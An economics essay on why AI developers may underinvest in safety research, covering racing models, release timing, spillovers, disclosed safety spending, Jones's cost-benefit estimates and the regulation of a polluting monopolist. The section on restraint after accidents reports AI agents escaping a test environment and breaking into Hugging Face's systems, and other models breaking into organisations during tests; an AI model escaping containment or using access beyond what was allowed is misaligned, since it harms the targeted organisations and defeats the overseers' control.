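Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one developer can convincingly commit to going slower and doing more safety work, its rivals should slow down too, and everyone may be better off. Gan is less optimistic, finding that a slight slowdown by one developer leads its rivals to slow down only if the prize is large compared with what each company would be worth without it. The prize has to be more than three times that value with three developers, and more than eight times with four. If it is smaller, the rivals speed up. In Gan's calculations, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all.

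Developers may also be unable to tell whether a rival has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) describes Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race as static, so companies in it cannot watch and respond to one another over time. *Racing to Ruin* uses a dynamic model, in which each company wants to stop if and only if the others do when the risk is high compared with profits. If the companies cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that another will give way first.

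*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) compares two companies' capabilities with a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. In this model, equally capable companies pause if they are slightly above the threshold but race if they are far above it. This is probably because each further step above the threshold adds no more danger than the one before, and often less, so a company already far above it has little to gain from stopping. An agreement to pause would therefore be easier to keep if companies made it early.

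A government could also enter the race itself. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a public project that puts safety before speed can help, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by leading private companies to be more careful. They also find that more competitors add to the danger, but a cautious entrant does not push its rivals to go faster as an ordinary one would. Rivals would presumably respond only if the project had a real chance of winning, so a small public laboratory that trains models well behind the frontier would give them little reason to change their behaviour.

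Bueno de Mesquita argues that AI companies may call for regulation out of self-interest, because a common rule would let each of them do more safety work without falling behind. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that government intervention could instead mainly protect the profits of established companies. The same rule could do both, since a limit that slows the race can also keep out a new competitor.

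### Releasing too early or waiting too long

Competition also affects how long developers test a product before selling it. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) consider two developers that can each release a product now or test it for one period first. Testing may miss a fault, but release shows whether the product is safe, and the developer can then withdraw it if it isn't. A developer that releases first keeps more than half the market if both products prove safe. Because AI companies use similar methods, a fault in one product makes a fault in the other more likely.

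A developer with no rivals gets the timing right only if it bears less than the full harm from an unsafe product. It collects only part of the benefit of a safe product, so it should bear the same fraction of the harm. If customers gain as much from the product as the developer does, that fraction is half.

With two developers, even the right liability may not be enough. Suppose a safe product earns $1 billion a period, an unsafe one costs its developer $1 billion, and each product has a 52% chance of being unsafe. Suppose also that testing finds every fault, the first developer to release keeps 80% of the market, and the correlation between the two products' safety is 0.5. The formulas of Choi and colleagues then give each developer the following expected profit over the two periods.

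| | Rival tests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests first | $302 million | $196 million |
| Developer releases now | $369 million | $282 million |

Each developer earns more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release untested products and earn $20 million less than if both had tested. If the chance of an unsafe product is 56%, each prefers to test if the other will, but fear that the other will release can still lead both to release. At 60%, both test. This race is more likely when the products are more alike, because if one is safe, the other is more likely to be safe too, and a developer that waits is then more likely to face an established competitor.

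The opposite problem arises when testing is poor and developers can learn more from a rival's release. Suppose the two products are either both safe or both unsafe, testing finds three-quarters of faults, the first to release keeps only 55% of the market, and the chance of a fault is 60%. If both developers release now, each expects $100 million. But if one lets its rival go first, it expects $180 million, because the rival's release shows whether its own product is safe, while the rival expects $20 million. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and expect $69 million each.

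That delay lowers the developers' combined profits. But society would still want both developers to wait if an unsafe product would do enough harm to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally. The race to release is therefore the more serious problem for dangerous systems. Its strength depends on how much a developer gains by being first, which is unclear because the lead in capability changes hands often but customers are slower to switch companies than to switch models.

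Choi and colleagues propose weakening the race by reducing the advantage of being first, for example through public support for openly available models. They would also give academic researchers more computing power, so that fewer systems share the same faults. They doubt that governments can do enough this way and think direct rules on risky releases may be necessary. In their paper, developers choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety research, so it does not show whether a dominant developer would spend more.

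### Selling to businesses

Many people use AI through another company's product. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies that use the same AI model for their customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the developer's. The developer still has a reason to make the model safer, because the agencies will pay more for a safer one.

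Business customers will not pay for all of the improvement, however. The developer has already spent the money on safety when it bargains with each business, so each business can keep part of the gain. Suppose a $6 million safety project would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the developer can recover only half of that $10 million through its fees, it will not do the project. The agencies could afford to make up the $1 million shortfall, but each negotiates only its own fee and has no reason to pay for a benefit to its competitors.

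Safety research can fall short by a larger proportion than the developer's payment for it does. In Tsoy's formulas, the developer's safety training is less useful to a business than training on the business's own data, and it has diminishing returns. If the usefulness of the developer's data grows with the square root of its quantity, and the businesses also do some safety training themselves, a developer that receives half the value of its safety work collects only about a quarter of the best amount of data. The developer's share of the value also depends on how it charges. With five businesses whose products are moderately similar, a developer with equal bargaining power keeps half the value under a flat subscription but about 43% if it charges for each use, because per-use fees raise the businesses' running costs.

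If the businesses do no safety training themselves, the developer may still invest too little, particularly if its bargaining power is low. But strong competition among the businesses pushes the developer to invest more, because each business is willing to pay for an advantage over the others.

The same rivalry leads businesses that do their own safety training to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. A business with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its competitors, so part of its gain comes at their expense. In the five-business example, a cut in accident costs is worth 2.3 times as much to the business that achieves it as to the industry as a whole. If doubling the training data halves the accident costs that more data can reduce, each business collects about 50% more data than would maximise the industry's profit.

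Businesses can invest more than is best for the industry without investing too much for society, because customers benefit from the lower prices. By Tsoy's measure of welfare, which adds customers' gains from buying the products to profits, the five businesses invest about 3% too little, while ten would invest about 3% too much. The measure leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers. Including that harm would raise the best level of safety, so the ten businesses might not be overinvesting.

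The analysis covers frequent, smaller errors that developers can reduce at a predictable rate with more training data, not catastrophes. No travel agency would pay a higher fee to prevent an epidemic that would hit its competitors just as hard, so bargaining between businesses and developers does little to support research on catastrophic risks.

#### Floors, fines and subsidies

In Tsoy's model, businesses do less safety work when the developer does more, so overall safety stays the same until the developer's work alone exceeds what the businesses would have chosen. A modest minimum requirement for the developer's research can therefore spare businesses duplicate work without making their products safer. A minimum safety standard for the finished products raises safety once it exceeds the level businesses would have reached anyway, and it does not make the developer do less. If the standard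 is too strict, businesses may stop using AI or the developer may leave the market.

Neither floor reduces total safety work, unlike the weak rules that Laufer and colleagues studied earlier. But Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which makes any floor look better than it would be in practice.

Who should receive a subsidy depends on whether business customers already do some safety training. If they do, subsidising them makes products safer, while a small subsidy to the developer mostly replaces work the businesses would have done. If they do none, the subsidy should go to the developer. Because the businesses benefit from the developer's work, the state could recover part of the cost by taxing them. Higher fines for accidents would increase safety work without public money, but would reduce profits and might slow the adoption of AI.

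### Using rivals' safety research

If developers can use one another's published safety research, each has a reason to let someone else pay for it. Suppose a new method costs $30 million and would save each of four developers $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. The method is worth $80 million to the four together, but none would develop it alone. If it cost $15 million, any of them could profitably develop it, but each would still prefer that another paid, so they might all wait.

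The single-developer example from the previous section can show how competition changes this incentive. Divide that market among n equal developers, each choosing how much to sell given what the others sell. Write a for A − θ(D − x), the most any customer would pay after deducting the cost of serving them and the developer's share of the harm. Each developer then earns (a/(n + 1))². If one of them makes a small cut in the harm per subscription, its profit rises by

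- 2nθa/(n + 1)² per unit of harm if it keeps the method secret
- 2θa/(n + 1)² per unit of harm if every developer can use the method.

The next table compares these gains with a single developer's, set at 100.

| Number of developers | Gain from a secret method | Gain from a published method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 89 | 44 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 |

When there are four developers, each gains only a quarter as much from a published method as from a secret one. Publishing also makes rivals' products cheaper to supply, and competition leads developers to pass much of the saving on to customers. Secrecy strengthens the incentive to do the research, but other developers' products stay less safe unless they pay to rediscover the method. A market with only one developer avoids both problems. All these gains are proportional to θ, so no developer has a reason to do the research if θ is zero.

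A developer has less reason to keep a safety discovery secret when a rival's failure would also hurt it. If a competitor's AI system could cause a global catastrophe, the developer gains by sharing any method that would prevent it with that competitor. But the developer still has too little reason to pay for the research, because it would receive only a small part of the benefit.

Sharing capabilities research has a different effect. Gan considers a case in which every developer publishes such findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each developer's research would bring all of them closer to danger, so they would slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, developers would publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could also use the findings. A rule requiring developers to publish everything would slow the race but also reduce the reward for safety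 research.

### Where the analyses agree and differ

In all these analyses, developers neglect benefits and harms to others. The analyses disagree about competition mostly because they differ on what a company gains by being safer or faster than its rivals. When the reward goes to whoever is first, as in the races studied by Gan and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competition draws effort away from safety or leaves less time for it. In Tsoy's analysis, customers can see accidents and bear their cost, so companies compete partly on safety and may do more safety work than they would collectively prefer. Choi and colleagues find both haste and delay because a developer can gain either by releasing first or by learning from a rival's earlier release.

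A dominant developer would therefore probably do more than competing ones to prevent a catastrophe that would destroy it too, and would have more reason to pay for safety methods that rivals could copy in a more competitive market. The case for a dominant developer is weaker for everyday errors, because it may face less pressure to fix them if customers can't easily leave. The number of developers has little effect on the incentive to do research on harm that falls entirely on outsiders. In the earlier example, four equal competitors would still do no safety research at θ = 0, but they would sell 80 million subscriptions instead of the single developer's 50 million, and the harm would rise with sales.

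## How much developers spend and how much would be worth spending

The theory so far gives reasons to expect too little safety research, but it doesn't show how much developers do or how much would be worth doing. Developers publish scattered figures on their safety research, in units that can't be added together. Economists have estimated how much would be worth doing by starting from what people will pay for a lower chance of dying.

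### What developers disclose

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he has given no number for the company as a whole. The fraction could be 10% or 40%, and those efforts include informing the public about the risks as well as research.

The more exact figures describe changes. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, announced several voluntary measures. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six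 weeks. Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

A hundred people would be a tenth of a technical staff of 1,000 but only a fiftieth of a staff of 5,000. Not all of them will do safety research. Anthropic's list includes protecting its models and technical secrets from theft, which a company has strong commercial reasons to do anyway. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which is valuable repair work but not research. The senior people may matter more than the headcount, since they would otherwise be leading capability work.

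In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had added about 20% to its computing needs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This is an operating expense, not research spending, and it rises as the models are used more.

According to reports in September, OpenAI was moving 5 to 10% of its computing power towards safety work. This figure is also a change, so it doesn't show the total share. The shift would double or triple safety work's share if it had been 5%, but increase it by only a quarter to a half if it had been 20%. The effect also depends on whether monitoring counts as safety work, because the new monitoring overhead alone could use all of the added computing power.

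Pausing work on a model can lower risk without adding to safety research. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model, the model's chip allocation fell by 59.2%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed chips, according to Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. That left only about 9% of Astra's original allocation for anything else.

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Anthropic has begun to work with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who could in principle check such numbers. Independent counts are scarce and rough. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) quotes a 2024 estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications are on safety. This estimate leaves out research that companies do not publish, and it counts a paper that took one student a month the same as one that took fifty engineers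 a year.

Company accounts don't show how much developers spend on safety research either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that, in one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. Safety research is an unknown share of that 73%, which also includes training, experiments and the company's own use of its models. The paper assumes that 5% of a developer's computing power goes to safety research, 50% to capability research and 45% to customers, but those shares come from a scenario.

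Even a reliable headcount wouldn't show how freely the staff can work. In October, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them and that fear and unclear rules were holding back safety work. The company replied that they had broken its policies on sensitive information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*.

### The 20% pledge

In 2023 OpenAI made the most specific promise any frontier developer had made about safety research. According to Gan, it pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence (systems far more capable than people) over the next four years.

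Commentators often shorten this to 20% of OpenAI's computing power, which would be a much larger promise. If a company had 100 units of computing power when it made the pledge and 1,000 units three years later, it could keep the pledge by giving safety research 20 units, which would by then be 2% of its total. If it spread those 20 units over the four years instead of providing all of them throughout, the share would be smaller still.

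Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* recounts that OpenAI disbanded the team responsible less than a year after making the promise, and that both the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The closure doesn't prove that the work stopped, because OpenAI could have continued the research elsewhere, but Leike's complaint is partly about compute, which the company had promised. Haykel's organisation, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wants a tax credit for safety research and so has a reason to stress the companies' failures.

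The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* summarises a New Yorker profile of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, which reports that the company disbanded several safety-focused teams. Altman explained the departures by saying that his "vibes" didn't fit with much traditional AI safety work.

The earlier models would predict as much, since customers would hardly have noticed whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

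### What a lower chance of disaster is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones makes the best-known attempt to work out the right amount to spend. He treats the danger from AI as a chance of death for everyone now alive, and applies the method governments use to decide whether a safer road is worth its cost.

If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and American agencies use roughly that figure. It is based on what people would pay to avoid small risks, not on the price at which anyone would agree to die.

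Jones then takes the following steps.

1. Suppose AI brings a 1% chance of killing everyone. Avoiding it is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, to the average American.
2. Output per person is about $85,000 a year, so removing the danger would be worth more than a full year's output.
3. If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5 to 10% of income a year.
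4. Money won't remove the whole danger, so the amount has to be adjusted for how much good the spending does.

This calculation doesn't include any value for future generations. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending against catastrophes, even without counting benefits to people in the distant future.

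Jones compares the result with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. He concedes that nobody has shown the 4% to be the right amount, so the comparison shows only that societies have accepted costs of that size.

For the fourth step he offers a quick formula. If s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

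s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

where δ is the chance of extinction and v is the value of a life divided by a year's consumption. The effectiveness of money is η, the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. With a risk of 1%, an effectiveness of 0.01 and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

A fuller model replaces the fixed η with a curve on which each further dollar does less than the one before:

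δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, x is spending, and α is how fast spending works. In the main case, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The next table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

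| Input | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Risk left |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| A fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Four-fifths of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
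| Life worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5 | 0.56% |

Among the inputs that describe AI itself, the size of the risk and the share of it that money can remove matter most to how much is worth spending. The best level of spending also depends on how quickly risk falls as spending rises. As that rate goes from low to moderate, the best level of spending doubles because research becomes worth buying, but it falls as the rate rises further because a smaller budget then removes most of the risk that money can remove.

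Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from ranges he thought plausible, including an initial risk between zero and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of cases. But in a third of cases it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. When he allowed an initial risk of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of cases where optimal spending was zero fell to 13%.

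### A problem with the units

By a simple calculation, the programme recommended in Jones's main case costs more than twice what it saves. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so spending 15.8% of it for ten years would cost each person about $88,000. That would lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at Jones's own value of $10 million a life.

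The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. The formula values a life at 180 years of consumption but measures spending as a share of a ten-year period. In ten-year periods, a life is worth 18. Using ten-year periods for both reduces the best spending in the main case from 15.8% to zero. The quick formula has a similar problem. It implies total spending of about $1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of one year's consumption, or 0.18% a year if the programme lasts ten years.

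This applies to the March 2025 draft. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), the published chapter, still concludes in its abstract that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most cases.

The case for heavy spending then depends much more on the size of the risk. With consistent units, the fuller model gives about 8% of GDP a year if the initial risk is 5%, and 15.8% if it is 10%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The best level of spending also depends on concern for others. At a risk of 1%, the model gives no spending for people who are entirely selfish, and about 5% of GDP for people who count one future generation as Jones does.

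The assumptions about effectiveness are at least as doubtful. Valuing each of 340 million American lives at $10 million, a $10 billion safety research programme pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 3 in a million. Jones's main case implies that the first $10 billion would lower it by only about 1.2 in a million. So if early safety research works two and a half times as well as he assumed, some spending is justified even at a risk of 1%.

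His curve spreads the gains over sums as large as a year's GDP, so the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the thousandth billion. In research, early spending is usually much more useful than later spending. When few people have studied a problem, the first hundred researchers may find the easy answers, and nobody could sensibly employ a hundred thousand. A curve that is steeper at the start would justify spending billions or tens of billions on AI safety, but not a tenth of GDP. But nobody has measured the slope, and no experiment could detect a change as small as "3 in a million".

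Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't tell exactly what the right number is.

### From "little" to "too little"

Growiec and Prettner estimate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption each year to avoid disaster, even if the chance of it is around 1%. They compare this with the 1 to 3% of AI publications that concern safety, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal".

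The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a share of papers and the other is a share of everything people consume. More importantly, the 10% is what people would pay for a guarantee that the disaster will not happen, and no laboratory offers one. A patient might pay $100,000 for a guaranteed cure, but that doesn't show that a hospital should spend $100,000 on a drug that probably won't work.

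*AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post written with the help of AI, makes a similar leap from Jones's paper. It puts the right amount for the United States at $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year, and its title means that actual funding is less than a thousandth of what it should be. The units are one problem. Another is that a thousandfold gap between two totals doesn't show what the next $1 billion would achieve. If there aren't enough people who can do the work, the money will raise their salaries before it produces more research.

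Society could also lower the risk by delaying AI or not building it. Jones assumes that AI will arrive whatever anyone does, while Growiec and Prettner also ask whether society should build it at all. In their main case, where the risk of extinction is immediate and one-off, society should build AI only if that risk is below 0.28%. Someone who believes the risk is 5% would therefore have a reason to delay or stop before deciding on a research budget.

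A developer can also combine delay with more safety research. In Gan's analysis, it can take computing power for safety research from its customers or from capability research. The direct increase in safety research is the same either way, but taking the computing power from capability research also slows the race, which gives safety researchers more time. However, customers then wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will eventually release to them.

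Whether a developer gives up less by taking computing power for safety research from capability research or from customers depends largely on how much capability research already uses. If it uses a great deal, losing a little hardly slows it. In Gan's calculations, capability research becomes the better source once it has about 64% of the total, so a developer like the one that uses 73% of its computing power for things other than serving paying customers should probably take the power from research. If the power comes from customers instead, and they lose the equivalent of about two months of service, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a safer version of the scenario.

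Gan defines catastrophe as a permanent loss of human control over AI, which need not kill everyone. If it did kill everyone, lowering its probability by 11 percentage points would be worth about $1.1 million to each person by Jones's method, far more than two months of AI services. The result assumes that extra computing power produces safety knowledge at a useful rate, which is also the unknown in Jones's model.

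The case that developers do too little is stronger when based on their incentives than on spending totals. Suppose the $10 billion programme lowers the chance of extinction by 30 in a million, which would be worth about $100 billion to Americans alone. A developer whose owners would suffer a thousandth of the harm would gain only $100 million from the programme, so it wouldn't fund it. This argument doesn't require knowing current spending or the ideal amount, only that some projects are worth much more to the public than to the company. If there were no such projects, a developer would be right to do very little, but if there are some, even a developer that already does a great deal could be passing them up.

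### Commercial reasons for safety

Amodei thinks market forces can supply much of what is missing. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and its rivals copy it. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few people have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

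Researchers are scarce, which gives them bargaining power, and they see more of a company's conduct than its customers do. Some work on catastrophic risks that no customer would pay for could therefore help a company recruit. Anthropic's success is also evidence that a reputation for caution need not ruin a company. Its stock market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest sum on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

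But the evidence for the hiring effect is a claim by the executive who benefits from it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what matters to recruits. He also objects that a company leading a race to the top has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, and so speeds it up. Amodei accepts that being ahead accelerates the field.

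The executives' own statements suggest that commercial reasons alone won't lead developers to do enough on safety, because it doesn't always pay for itself. Amodei described the setbacks to Anthropic's launches as "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports OpenAI as saying that pausing its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had to decide without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Altman has said he would be willing to tell investors that a decision was "extremely against your financial interest", in an interview relayed by Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*.

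Executives may exaggerate such sacrifices. According to the Los Angeles Times, some critics thought the calls for a slowdown were meant to win over investors before the companies sold shares. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slower race while his company was winning it. He expects any new technology to bend "toward money" unless regulation changes what the market rewards.

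Comparing two waiting periods gives a rough idea of how far a company will go alone. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future models. Amodei proposes a legally required first wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build its successors, with an exception for safety work. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, but the voluntary wait is less than a quarter of the one he wants imposed on everyone, as the analyses of racing would predict.

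### Restraint after accidents

Most of the changes in 2026 followed a series of accidents. In July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman told Fortune that the breach led to the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

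OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company strengthened its safeguards after the July break-in. It restructured its research systems to cut clusters of computers off from the internet, and it now thinks frontier models should train without a live connection. It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet its safety standards. Disconnecting computers was already a known precaution, so a lack of research doesn't explain the delay in doing it.

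OpenAI's leaders also had warning, but concern about a future danger was not enough to protect the safety budget from more immediate demands. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls a night in mid-2023 when early results convinced him and a colleague that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than people in their lifetime. The company made its 20% pledge that year, before any such accident, and disbanded the team within a year.

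Anthropic's delay fits the pattern less neatly. Amodei says that no safety or security incident prompted it, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. But it came four months after the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests, and after similar disclosures by Meta and Google. Capabilities were also advancing quickly, which could have caused both the accidents and the caution. The order of events therefore suggests that the accidents led to the caution, but it can't show what the companies would have done in a year with fewer accidents.

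A company that learns from accidents is still better than one that doesn't. Learning this way may even work tolerably well for frequent, limited failures, because each one shows the developer a cost it had overlooked. But it works only if others find out about the failures. KTVU's list includes three break-ins by Google's Gemini in May. Google disclosed them in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about them, so they could not affect its reputation before then.

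Developers can't learn from the disasters in Jones's calculation, because the first one would leave no survivors. Smaller accidents can serve as warnings only if they resemble the larger one. Developers learned from the break-ins of 2026 to isolate their test systems, and probably increased their budgets for monitoring agents as a result. The break-ins gave them much less reason to study how a model might help someone make a virus, since there had been no publicly known incident of that kind.

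## Cleaner technology under a polluting monopoly

If developers change course mainly after accidents, there is a case for regulating them, but a regulator would still have to decide what to do. Environmental economists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, which is how a government should treat a monopolist that pollutes. They use the word "abatement" for a polluter's efforts to lower its emissions, including research into cleaner technology.

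### Taxing a monopolist

The textbook remedy for pollution is a tax equal to marginal damage, the harm done by one more unit of emissions. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that such a tax can make things worse if the polluter is a monopolist, because a monopolist already sells too little and the tax reduces its sales further.

In a market with the numbers used for the examples in *The Strategic Use of Innovation to Influence Environmental Policy* (Moner-Colonques and Rubio, 2015), the keenest customer would pay $98 more than the product costs to make, and the firm has to lower its price by $1 for each further unit it sells. Without a tax, the firm sells 49 units. If each unit does $60 of damage and the firm can pollute less only by producing less, the right number of sales is 38, because only 38 customers value the product at more than its production cost plus the damage.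 A $60 tax would cut sales to 19 and lower total surplus from $662 to $542. A $22 tax would cut sales to 38 and raise surplus to $722.

If the damage were only $20 a unit, the firm would sell too little, as in the earlier subscription example. The best tax would then be negative, a subsidy of $58 a unit.

In 1980 A. H. Barnett worked out the best tax for a monopolist that can also clean up its production. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1998), in *Does Government Precommitment Promote Environmental Innovation?*, give it as

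t = D′ − (p/|ε|) × (dq/ds)

where D′ is marginal damage, p is the price and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. The term p/|ε| is the gap between the price and the revenue the firm gains from selling one more unit, so it measures market power. The last term, dq/ds, is the output lost for each unit by which the tax lowers emissions.

In the example, the gap is $38 when the firm sells 38 units. Without filters, the firm must produce one unit less to avoid each unit of emissions, so the best tax is the $60 damage minus the $38 gap, or $22. If the firm can also install filters, they provide part of the cut in emissions, so the tax reduces output less and the best tax is closer to the damage. It is about $45 with Moner-Colonques and Rubio's figures for the cost of cleaning up.

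Market power therefore lowers the best pollution tax but does not always rule one out. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, found that such taxes might still be useful under monopoly if the distortion from market power is small. The companies that sell filters to polluters may also have market power. *The Pigouvian Tax Rule in the Presence of an Eco-Industry* finds that the best tax then depends on whether the polluter or the filter seller has more. Overpriced filters lead the polluter to buy too few, which is a reason for a higher tax.

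### The commitment problem

A tax leads a firm to invest in cleaner technology only if the firm expects the tax to last. But once the firm has invested, the government can reset the tax, and the best tax may have changed. A firm that foresees this will choose its investment partly to influence the later tax. Economists say a regulator has commitment if it can announce a policy and keep to it after firms have invested.

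Petrakis and Xepapadeas compare two orders of events. With commitment:

1. The government sets the tax.
2. The monopolist chooses its abatement.
3. The monopolist chooses its output.

Without commitment:

1. The monopolist chooses its abatement.
2. The government sets the tax.
3. The monopolist chooses its output.

They think the order without commitment is often more realistic, because a firm's technology lasts for years and a government can change a tax through ordinary legislation.

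In their 1998 paper, research makes every unit of the product cleaner. Each unit emits v − w, where w is the improvement from research that costs γw²/2, and each unit of emissions does damage d however much the firm emits in total. When the government sets the tax last, it chooses

t = 2d − A/(v − w)

where A is what the keenest customer would pay above the cost of production. More abatement raises w, which lowers the tax.

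The government cuts the tax to increase sales of the cleaner product, not to reward the firm. A cleaner product should reach more customers, but a monopolist sells to too few, and the tax is the government's only way to change that. The firm knows this, so it has two reasons to abate. It will pay tax on fewer emissions, and at a lower rate.

Together these reasons lead the firm to abate too much. The government's later tax brings sales to the right level for whatever technology the firm has chosen, so only the amount of abatement can be wrong. A small improvement in cleanliness saves society d on every unit sold but raises the firm's profit by 2d per unit. The firm therefore keeps abating after the benefit to society of further abatement has fallen below its cost.

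Suppose that the keenest customer would pay $100 above cost and that each unit does $70 of damage before any abatement. In a mid-range case calculated by Petrakis and Xepapadeas, the firm would ideally make each unit 9% cleaner. It makes each unit 4% cleaner with commitment and 23% cleaner without it. That extra abatement lowers the tax on a unit's original emissions from about $38 to $10. Welfare, meaning total surplus after damage and research costs, reaches 95% of the optimum with commitment and 59% without it. In their more extreme cases, the firm spends so much on abatement without commitment that welfare is negative.

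### Two papers with opposite conclusions

Petrakis and Xepapadeas concluded in 1998 that welfare is always higher if the government can commit to its tax. But their 2001 paper, *To Commit or Not to Commit*, found that with a monopolist, welfare, abatement and profits are all higher without commitment, and the tax is generally lower.

In the 1998 paper they had assumed that each unit of emissions did the same harm, but in the 2001 paper they assumed that each additional unit did more harm than the last. They had already warned in a 1998 footnote that constant marginal damage was a restrictive assumption and probably drove the welfare result, a point they credited to the economist Massimo Motta.

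They had also changed the technology. In their 2001 model, abatement removes emissions after production, as a filter on a chimney does, instead of making each unit cleaner. Emissions are therefore output minus abatement, q − w. Either change could have caused the reversal, but Moner-Colonques and Rubio keep the 2001 technology and change only the damage. In their calculations, a tax without commitment gives higher welfare than one with commitment if marginal damage rises, and lower welfare if it is constant. They also report that Petrakis and Xepapadeas found in 2003 that, when marginal damage rises, welfare is higher without commitment under either technology, as long as the monopolist stays in the country. The difference in marginal damage is therefore a better explanation for the conflicting results than the difference in technology.

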